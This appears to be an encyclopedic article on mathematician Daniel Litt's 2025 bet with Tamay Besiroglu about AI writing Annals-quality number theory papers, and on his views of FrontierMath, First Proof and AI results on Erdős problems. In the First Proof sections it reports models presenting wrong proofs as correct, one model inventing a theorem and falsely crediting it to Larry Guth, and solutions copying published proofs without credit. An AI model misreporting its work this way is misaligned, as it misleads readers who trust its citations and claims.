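# Daniel Litt's assessments of AI mathematics and his bet with Tamay Besiroglu

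## What did Litt and Besiroglu bet on?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, tests AI models on research mathematics and comments publicly on their performance. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 no AI system would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. Litt gave odds of three to one. He conceded in August 2026, although no model had yet met the terms.

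Litt had met this standard himself. According to the University of Toronto, he works in algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) and number theory (the study of whole numbers). The Canadian Mathematical Society credits him with nearly 30 articles over 15 years in *Dr. Daniel Litt to receive the 2025 Cathleen Synge Morawetz Prize*. The prize honours three of them, all joint work on Riemann surfaces (surfaces on which one can do calculus with complex numbers). One, "Canonical representations of surface groups", written with Aaron Landesman, takes up 75 pages of the 2024 *Annals*. In January 2026, about ten years after his doctorate, Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast that it was still his only paper there, though he had a few in comparable journals.

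Besiroglu's background is in AI research. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the technology, and he was still there when he made the bet, but he left a few weeks later. On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, announced Mechanize, a start-up that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for automating the whole economy. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, covered the move the following week. Litt has since correctly described Besiroglu as a co-founder of Mechanize, but the company had not been announced at the time of the bet.

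### The thread that led to the wager

On 9 March 2025 Litt began a thread on X that made fun of predictions about AI. "They're going to automate you," he wrote, and imagined an AI that would smell flowers for people and then be the flower too. Litt recalled in an August 2026 interview, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that Besiroglu joined the discussion and proposed a bet. He said people had been dramatically overstating what models could do at the time, though he thought many of those claims had since come true.

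Litt told Besiroglu that models would probably be doing research mathematics to a high standard within the next couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner. Litt also thought it quite likely that AI would contribute to an *Annals* paper by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would produce one alone. An *Annals* paper by a mathematician who had used a model to find a reference would not have helped Besiroglu win the bet.

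Besiroglu did not think highly of that spring's models. In the Mechanize announcement, Barnett and colleagues called them unreliable, weak at handling long contexts and liable to go off course when carrying out long plans. Litt described much the same weakness to Epoch AI in January 2026. He said no model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he considered this the biggest obstacle to autonomous research in mathematics, as in other kinds of work. The two men largely agreed about what the models lacked but disagreed about how many years it would take to develop.

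### The terms

The two worked out the terms on X, and Besiroglu wrote them up on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, mostly with play money. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) frames the bet as a claim about what the best AI models of March 2030 would be able to do.

The papers had to be in number theory and as good as those published in the *Annals* in 2025. The year mattered because a journal's standards could shift a good deal if AI made once-difficult papers easy to write. The papers did not have to be accepted by the journal, or even submitted to it.

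The AI had to work autonomously, with no detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics. This is hard for an outsider to check. One trader on the market was wary of betting against AI because, with hundreds of billions of dollars on offer for apparent advances, a company might claim an autonomous result when people had secretly guided the model.

Each paper could cost at most $100,000 in inference compute, the computing needed to run a trained model. Training costs did not count. Litt explained the figure as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He doubted that anyone would spend $100,000 on a trial, but told Epoch AI that if a model were doing the job for $1,000 in 2031, the bet would be easy to decide. This suggests he was willing to use evidence from shortly after the deadline to judge what had been possible before it.

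A limit per paper also leaves unclear whether the cost of failed attempts counts. A trader asked whether it would be enough to run thousands of AIs and get more than one good paper, or whether the expected cost of each good paper had to stay within $100,000. Someone replying on the page favoured the expected cost, subject to Besiroglu's agreement. On that reading, a model that costs $10,000 per attempt just qualifies if it succeeds one time in ten, but not if it succeeds one time in fifty, because each good paper then costs $500,000 on average.

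The last term made Litt the judge. Because his own money was at stake, he said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in an unclear case.

On 21 March 2025 Besiroglu clarified that the AI must do novel research, not just produce text that could pass for it. Two days later he confirmed that the $100,000 would not be adjusted for inflation. In May a trader asked whether one paper would be enough. Besiroglu replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms, and Litt then said that the bet was about a capability, so the AI had to be able to repeat the feat. As an exception, he said traders should expect Besiroglu to win if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

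These two rules conflict slightly, because a single result can be either a breakthrough or a fluke. Litt's example of a fluke, which he gave to Epoch AI, was a model finding one weird counterexample to a major conjecture. Such a result might well be fit for the *Annals*, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could produce another. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, would presumably need so much new mathematics that nobody would ask for a second demonstration.

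Litt's descriptions of the bet have varied. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* includes a February 2026 statement in which he set the standard at "the best few papers published in 2025".

| | Besiroglu, 2025 | Litt in Marginal Revolution, February 2026 | Litt in Be Giant, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Standard | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
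| Cost | $100,000 of inference compute per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Judge | Litt | Litt | Litt |

Taken literally, the February standard is higher, because the *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, by one trader's count, and they cannot all be among the year's best few. But the February version also drops the restriction to number theory, which makes the test easier, since a model could qualify in any branch of mathematics. By August Litt had gone back to the original standard and field, so the February wording was probably a loose paraphrase rather than a change in what he thought he had agreed to.

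### What the odds imply

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked three times as much, $750. Let *p* be the probability that AI meets the terms in time. Litt wins $250 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $750 with probability *p*, so his expected gain in dollars is:

250(1 − *p*) − 750*p* = 250 − 1000*p*

| Chance that AI succeeds | Litt's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | +$230 |
| 10% | +$150 |
| 25% | $0 |
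| 50% | −$250 |
| 63% | −$380 |

Litt would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he had reason to accept the bet if he put the chance at 25% or less. Someone who put it at 2% would also have taken his side, and would have expected to make more from it. Accepting these odds still showed more confidence that AI would fail than accepting an even bet would have, because anyone who put the chance below 50% could have accepted even money. Besiroglu had reason to accept if he put the chance at 25% or more, so he did not need to think that AI would probably succeed. All this assumes that both men were trying to come out ahead on average, and $750 is a small enough sum that either might have bet partly for the sake of the argument.

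Litt's own statements are better evidence of his estimate. In the original thread he called the outcome "quite unlikely", which could mean 25% or much less. When Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked him about the 25% figure in January 2026, Litt first said that he had probably moved further towards his own side since making the bet. He then said that 25% felt a little low, and ended up at around 25% or slightly higher. He said he was going mainly on "vibes". A month later he expected to lose the bet.

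### The market on the bet

Traders on Manifold were more optimistic about AI than Litt was. A market's price there is a rough collective estimate of the probability, because a trader who thinks it is too low can profit by buying. The price on Besiroglu's market was 63% on 28 October 2025. By 17 December it had fallen to 56% on the page Besiroglu maintained, and on 19 April 2026, with the question still open, it was back at 63%. Between October and April, the number of traders rose from 190 to 293 and trading volume doubled. At 63%, Litt's expected loss on the bet was $380.

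The price is an imperfect measure of expected AI progress, because most of the stakes were play money and traders were also predicting Litt's ruling. His promise to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases should have pushed the price up somewhat. Traders' opinions on the page varied widely. One who had tried using models in research put the chance in single digits, arguing that the models made serious errors on any question that was not standard, while an *Annals* paper might need 25 pages or more of unusual argument without a mistake. Another suggested that an AI could take a shorter route by finding a construction that mathematicians had thought impossible, then writing a paper on its consequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for constructions in a similar way, by generating and testing programs.

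### Why the bet was a poor proxy

Litt and Besiroglu's underlying disagreement was about whether AI would gain an absolute advantage over mathematicians, meaning that it would do mathematics better than the best humans. Comparative advantage, by contrast, depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. Papers of *Annals* quality were meant to be a measurable stand-in for absolute advantage.

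Litt saw early on that the bet was an imperfect proxy. In the comments on Besiroglu's market, he wondered what he should do if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and hoped the outcome would be more obvious than that. In July 2025 he opened a second market, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (Litt, 2025), to ask the question directly. He mentioned "some minor problems" with the bet as a proxy and set a test that covers every area of research and includes making definitions and conjectures. Publicly available tools would have to outperform most professional mathematicians, including Litt, by 17 July 2028. Traders put the chance at 34% on 25 July, and the price on Manifold was 30% on 3 August. Some of the gap between these prices and those on the original bet comes from the earlier deadline, so comparing the two markets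 does not cleanly measure how much harder absolute advantage is.

Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that the minor problems had become "a very poor proxy". He argued from the example of human mathematicians, some of whom write about one *Annals* paper a year, far more cheaply than he could. He called them much more capable than he is, but they have no absolute advantage over him, because he proves theorems that they have not proved and perhaps could not prove in the same time. Mathematicians know different techniques and think in different ways. Maxim Kontsevich, a Fields medalist, is one of the strongest mathematicians alive, and others still have plenty to do. Litt suggested thinking of a model as one more mathematician, very good at certain problems and bad at others, though he said the three or four leading models differed from one another much less than people do.

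Burnham pressed Litt on cost and speed, asking whether Litt's own brain could outdo every other mathematician in the world if it were put in a data centre and could live through 100 subjective years in a minute. Litt thought it could not. He would hope to do a lot of good mathematics, but some styles of thinking did not suit him, and other people's work would still be very valuable.

One trader made an argument about what a win for Besiroglu would mean. At $100,000 a paper, reproducing the 40 or so *Annals* papers published in a year would cost $4 million. For $400 million, a company could buy a hundred times as many, which the trader guessed would be worth more than a year of all human research in mathematics. The multiplication is right, but the argument assumes that a model able to write some *Annals* papers could write as many as a company would pay for, on any subject. If the model can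 handle only certain kinds of problem, more money buys more papers of those kinds.

The proxy would be more reliable if narrow ability soon became general. A trader on the original market argued that it would, expecting models that reached the *Annals* threshold to become dominant in less than about two years. Another trader put the chance of AI competing with top mathematicians above 70% and the chance of it dominating them below 35%, reasoning that some parts of mathematics are like chess and others are not. Litt had started closer to the first view. He told Be Giant that he had imagined a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but that this was "definitely not true" of the models of August 2026.

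## What did Litt learn from his own tests, FrontierMath and First Proof?

Litt had been testing language models for years before the bet. In 2020 he used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. In April 2022 a model gave him a correct proof of Fermat's Little Theorem, which says that if *p* is prime and *a* is any whole number, then *p* divides *a*ᵖ − *a*. For example, if *p* = 5 and *a* = 2, then 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is a multiple of 5. Students learn the theorem in a first number theory course, and textbooks contain many proofs of it, so the model could have succeeded largely by recall.

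On 1 February 2025 Litt judged that o3-mini-high, a reasoning model OpenAI had released the day before, was useful for research. Five weeks later he posted the thread in which he made fun of predictions about automation. He saw no conflict between the two, because a model can be useful to mathematicians long before it can do research without them.

### How much help does a model need?

Litt judged how close a model was to working alone by how much guidance it needed. He once spent eight hours trying to get a simple counterexample from GPT-5 Pro, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, without giving it any hints. A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim is false. A mathematician who already knows one can easily give too much away, since even naming the right kind of object may be most of the solution.

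He later decided that needing a one-sentence hint was only weak evidence against automation. One argument for this is that software can supply hints too. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible one-sentence hints for a problem and only one works. A scaffold, meaning software that runs a model many times and checks the results, could try all 1,000 and keep any answer that passes. At $1 a run, that would cost $1,000. The argument works best for counterexamples, which are often easy to check. With a long proof, someone would have to read up to 1,000 attempts, nearly all wrong, unless the model wrote them in a language such as Lean, where a computer can check every step.

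Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that he had found models much better in some areas of mathematics than in others. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, and when he needed one, he now started by having a model write code to explore it. In his own field, algebraic geometry, he thought models mostly searched the literature for the statement or something close to it, then added a step or two of reasoning.

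He illustrated the difference with two searches for a counterexample. A model can try to refute an inequality by writing a program that tests many numbers. There is probably no program worth writing to refute a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold (an object that geometers attach to a certain three-dimensional shape), so the model has to pick a candidate, work out its properties by argument and, if that candidate fails, think of a better one.

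Some of Litt's papers present a single beautiful construction, and he very much wanted to automate the search for more. The obvious method is to run a model in a loop, ask it for an interesting example of some phenomenon and keep a list of what it has already tried. Litt said this failed essentially every time in algebraic geometry because the models could not work through even one interesting example.

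He also asked models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem. The ideas were almost always nonsense, and he could not remember a promising one for a deep problem. He guessed that better literature search had raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two. Others reported larger gains, and Litt thought some of them might be right, especially in optimisation. He believed OpenAI's experts in that field had helped to train the models. But he suspected that many people were enjoying a new tool without measuring what it did for them.

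### Counting papers on the Hodge conjecture

Litt also tracked what other people were producing with models. In September and October 2025 he counted the algebraic geometry papers on the preprint site arXiv that mentioned the Hodge conjecture in the title or abstract. The conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same sort inside it. He found 12 or 13 papers, and all but one were nonsense. About six authors had posted such papers more than once. He could not prove that language models had written the papers, but he thought the style made it clear.

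The conjecture used to be fairly safe from cranks, because an amateur could hardly write a comprehensible sentence about it. Litt once recognised a nonsensical paper in about ten seconds, but now he needed a few minutes. The worst offender's paper had a reasonable, even interesting, introduction, and Litt had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense.

A dozen papers on one famous problem are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole, and Litt gave no figure for earlier years, but his point about the effort of checking does not depend on the trend. He worried more about a less obvious case, in which a graduate student stuck on one step lets a model fill it with a false proof, and the resulting paper might be 99% correct but have no value.

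### FrontierMath and the problem of knowledge

Benchmarks need less of this checking because a computer can mark the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. OpenAI funded the project.

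In February 2026 Litt cited model scores of about 40% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 32% on Tier 4. He had told Epoch AI the month before that a person who could match such scores would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models were not doing successful research. He argued that this was because the same question tests different things in a person and in a model.

Suppose a solution depends on an intermediate fact. A person who has never come across it must suspect that such a fact exists, see that it would help, and then prove it or find it in a paper. This takes reasoning, so the question is a good test of a person. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature may already know the fact, in which case the question mainly tests its knowledge. Litt said that the hard part of a problem is sometimes understanding a paper well enough to put numbers into one of its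 formulas, and models can read papers.

Burnham offered some supporting evidence in the same interview. Epoch AI had run Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath, where each problem has three ratings. Background measures how advanced and obscure the knowledge required is, execution measures how long and fiddly the solution is, and creativity was supposed to come closest to the kind of reasoning Litt had in mind. Gemini's scores fell as the background and execution ratings rose, but showed no correlation with creativity. Litt wondered whether Gemini knew less about advanced topics than its rivals, but Burnham said GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

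This fits Litt's account, since a step that required imagination from a person might be routine for a model that had seen it before. But the creativity ratings may also have been too unreliable to correlate with anything. It is much harder to judge how creative a solution is than how much background a problem needs.

Asking a model about something too new to be in its training data can help separate knowledge from reasoning. Litt's example was "Gestalten", a new kind of space whose theory the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. He said a model could look up the paper but could not develop a feel for the new objects by playing with them over time, as a person would. He thought that teaching a model a new subject meant training a new model, which costs far more than asking a mathematician to learn the subject.

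Litt also thought the way people write benchmark problems makes them easier than they look. Busy mathematicians tend to submit something they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough to solve it. Those who try to write something harder may go outside their own field and produce a problem that is hard for them but easy for a specialist. One contributor to Tier 4 had avoided both pitfalls by giving himself a two-week research project and seeing what came out of it. Litt expected models to soon saturate any benchmark limited by what a person can do in a few hours.

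They did so within the year. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

Some of the apparent progress since February comes from corrections to the benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the version it released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. If models could get no credit on a third of the problems, the highest possible score was about 67%, and a model that scored 40% had solved about 60% of the valid problems. The scores Litt cited were therefore probably too low, and models were closer to saturating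 the benchmark than he could have known.

Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems, whose answers cannot be looked up. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

### The first round of First Proof

FrontierMath uses only problems whose answers a computer can check, so it leaves out proving things, which is most of what mathematicians do. Litt told Epoch AI that in some areas of algebraic geometry, no interesting question has such an answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that require proofs.

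On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg, Hairer and colleagues published *First Proof*, which poses ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but had never made the proofs public, so no model could have seen them in training. They kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, describes the questions as lemmas, results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Each had a proof of at most five pages.

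Litt expected AI to solve two or three of the ten problems and thought four or five plausible. Across all attempts, six to eight solutions appeared correct. The results surprised Litt, and Howlett (2026) also described them as surprising in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Only a month earlier, Litt had told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or medium question at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. He added that people could probably get somewhat more out of the existing models with some work, but he underestimated how much. He may also have been judging by weaker models than the ones that did best. He had been describing public models, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that companies' internal systems vastly outperformed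 their public ones in the first round.

Litt said that models had presented wrong proofs as correct, that much of the writing in the AI solutions was poor, and that it was often unclear how much people had helped. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had used "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. The introduction calls this strictly against the rules. The organisers could not enforce the rules because participants ran their own systems and nobody formally graded the results.

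Litt did not think these defects justified dismissing the result. In the January interview he had already described how mathematicians explain away a problem solved by AI: they read the proof and decide that the problem must have been easy. He suggested asking whether they would have been excited if a person had shown them the same proof. He also defended proofs that succeed by patient, unoriginal work, because grinding through a problem is a valuable skill in a mathematician. By that standard, a correct proof of a lemma that a colleague needed would be welcome even if it was dull.

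### The second round

The organisers designed the second round to remove the doubts about the first. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that they ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help once a run had started. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *Nature* called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

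The ten problems had known proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors had already tried all ten on several leading models in April, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models had solved none of them. The organisers dropped two other candidates because the answers followed quickly from published results.

| System | Main model used | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
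| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Together the four systems passed seven problems, about as many as the pooled attempts in February had appeared to solve. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that can call on several companies' models, passed one more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 27 times as much. It might have passed seven if faults in its connection to OpenAI had not stopped it from producing anything on one problem. All of these costs were a tiny fraction of the $100,000 that Litt's bet allowed for a single paper, although a lemma is only a small part of a paper.

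Three of the problems bear on Litt's argument about knowledge and reasoning. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved, in the *Annals*, that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof he replaced the paper with a surface made of stretched and squeezed triangles, so that a model could not simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new problem, all by translating his published proof. Some copied his terminology and even the letters he used as labels, without crediting him. Litt had described the same difference that Schwartz predicted for this problem: a good graduate student who knew the proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years.

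Litt had said that models could not work with unfamiliar objects, but four AI systems did so on a problem that defined the object in full. Sucharit Sarkar, a topologist at UCLA, asked whether a certain space could always be shrunk to a point. He had defined the space with two colleagues and thought the definition was completely new, so the main difficulty was understanding it. The three mathematicians had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim before they looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, even the one that passed nothing else. However, Sarkar's definition takes up less than a page, and learning a whole theory such as Scholze's is a much bigger task.

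The third problem concerned an equation for heat flow with random noise and an abrupt push whenever the temperature crosses zero. The question was whether it could have more than one stable long-run distribution. Three mathematicians had needed four or five weeks to prove that it could not. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way for $313 and established a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The techniques were known, but the system combined them in a way the specialists had not, so the proof is hard to describe as mere recall.

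The referees still found the defects that Litt had noticed in February. Solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and hard ones only briefly. On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The rest of its proof followed trivially. Guth's referees easily caught the invented theorem, but a reader who trusted the citation would have missed it.

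### Results since then

In October 2026 the organisers ran a third round, with problems whose known proofs ran up to 12 pages. To discourage confident wrong answers, they gave them negative marks, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, without a scaffold, solved seven. Together, the systems solved all ten. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

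First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five entrants, including Humanize, a scaffold built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Humanize solved none of the problems, at a cost of about $2,000, and the referees judged it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. The leading systems had become better at crediting other people's work, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Their writing was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

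## How did Litt judge AI results on Erdős problems?

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand questions, mostly about whole numbers and ways of counting and arranging things. Some are famous, while others he mentioned only once, in a paper, and hardly anyone has worked on them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the total as 1,217, with 652 unsolved.

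The site lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution. He cannot have read everything relevant to so many questions, and mathematicians sometimes answer one without knowing that Erdős asked it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of the proofs were years old.

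### Ten old solutions announced as new

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

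OpenAI's staff at first described GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems accurately. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes a 12 October post by Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, who praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search and said it had found that Problem 339 was solved 20 years ago. Days later Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that Bloom called this a dramatic misinterpretation, since the model had only found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil's post was soon gone.

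Press coverage quoted Bloom and Hassabis but not Litt, and no comment of his from that week has been found. The closest is a general remark to Scientific American in February 2026 that "certain corners of the Internet" had "vastly overhyped" every individual result. By then AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding earlier work. In at least two cases a model had written a new proof with little human help.

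People trying to be careful also mistook old results for new ones. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a model to solve Problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site found that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

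### How Litt decides whether a result is impressive

Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that when an AI solves a problem, this is partly evidence that the AI is capable and partly evidence that the problem is easy. To separate the two, he wanted to know how hard people had tried to solve the problem. Even a new solution is weak evidence that the AI is capable if nobody had looked for one. Litt calls a problem "attention-bottlenecked" if it is open mainly because few people have worked on it.

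In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of a few fixed numbers, to Aristotle, a system built by the start-up Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean. But Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known theorem, which apparently nobody had noticed.

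Aristotle did not solve the harder version, which includes the condition, but few people seem to have worked on that either. Litt pointed out that the 1996 paper containing it had only 14 citations, many of them probably for other problems in the paper. But he thought citations were a poor measure of difficulty, because plenty of papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making progress on it.

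Litt also asked whether a proof contained a new idea. He admitted that this was hard to define, and suggested waiting five years to see how many further results people proved with it. He applied a similar standard to his own work. He and Aaron Landesman had recently solved a 40-year-old problem, but did not publish the solution in the *Annals* because it had turned out not to be that interesting. Another reason for caution, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, is that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed.

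Both questions make it easy to raise the standard after seeing a result, because almost any proof looks easier once someone has found it. To guard against this, Litt asked whether the same proof would have excited him if a person had written it. He said he would have found that winter's Erdős solutions cool if they had come from a person, and he felt the same about the AI's work.

This test is fair because it holds people and machines to the same standard, but it depends on the judge's taste. Litt's question about effort is more objective, since anyone can ask it before a solution appears. But he also said that basically all problems are limited by how much attention they get, because mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand a typical statement. Someone who took that literally could dismiss any AI success by saying the problem had received too little attention.

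The best protection is to name hard problems in advance, as Litt recommended and did himself. One of his choices was the inverse Galois problem for M23, which asks whether the roots of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients have a particular pattern of symmetry. People had tried and failed to solve it, and he said he would be very excited if a person or an AI succeeded.

### From olympiad problems to Problem 1196

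In August 2025 Litt said it was odd, given what models could do, that they had not settled many "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that someone had cared about enough to put in print and, ideally, had spent a few hours on. By January he thought such results had arguably begun to appear, and he expected many more within a year, but he rated the problems solved so far no higher than easy or medium olympiad questions.

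That month Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

In April, Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a more significant Erdős problem. Problem 1196, which dates from 1966, is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* quotes UCLA mathematician Terence Tao as saying that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. They translated it into probability. ChatGPT kept the problem in its original terms and used a formula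 well known in related areas. Its proof was badly written, and experts had to work out what it was doing.

*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Litt called this result "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. The higher rating fits his standards, because specialists had worked on the problem for years and the proof contained an idea that they could use elsewhere. Price, Barreto, Tao and others published a paper in May that used the method to prove a second conjecture, from 1966, and gave a short proof of a theorem that co-author Jared Duker Lichtman had spent four years proving.

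Litt was still fairly unimpressed by AI's results as a whole, but he told Castelvecchi that the sceptics were wrong about its potential. He thought models had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, reasoned well and could work without tiring, so he was puzzled that they were not already making big discoveries. Castelvecchi's article appeared on 21 May 2026, the day after OpenAI announced a big discovery.

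### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose you can put *n* points anywhere on a flat surface and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives almost 2*n* pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit gives more. Two points are then one unit apart when they are five steps apart in a straight line, or three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid has 12 partners, which makes about 6*n* pairs in a large grid.

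Erdős showed that with a well-chosen spacing, the number of partners per point grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but extremely slowly. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, for any *ε* greater than zero, a large enough set of *n* points would have at most *n* to the power 1 + *ε* pairs at unit distance.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the construction and simplifies the proof. The proof starts from the fact that each point of a square grid can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Other number systems, called number fields, contain similar sets of points. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The field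 that contains Erdős's grid has degree two.

The natural generalisation is to choose one of these fields and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, explains that this only gives Erdős's bound again, so there was no sign that changing the field would help. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and used fields of higher and higher degree, which produced grids in many dimensions that it then projected onto the plane.

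Both the number of points and the number of partners per point can then grow exponentially with the degree. Suppose a field of degree *d* gives 100ᵈ points with an average of 2ᵈ partners each. The number of partners is about the number of points to the power 0.15, for every *d*. Any fixed power above zero is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

Alon and colleagues worked out an explicit value for the power, only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised it to 0.014 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). With that power, ten times as many points means about 3% more partners per point. The true maximum is still unknown. The best upper limit, from 1984, allows *n* to the power 4/3 pairs.

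### Why this result excited Litt

Sellke and Sawhney, who had found the ten old solutions the previous October, asked Litt to check the proof for OpenAI. He knew little about the unit distance problem but was familiar with the infinite sequences of number fields that the model had used. He soon convinced himself that the proof was correct and spent much of the following weekend thinking about how to improve it.

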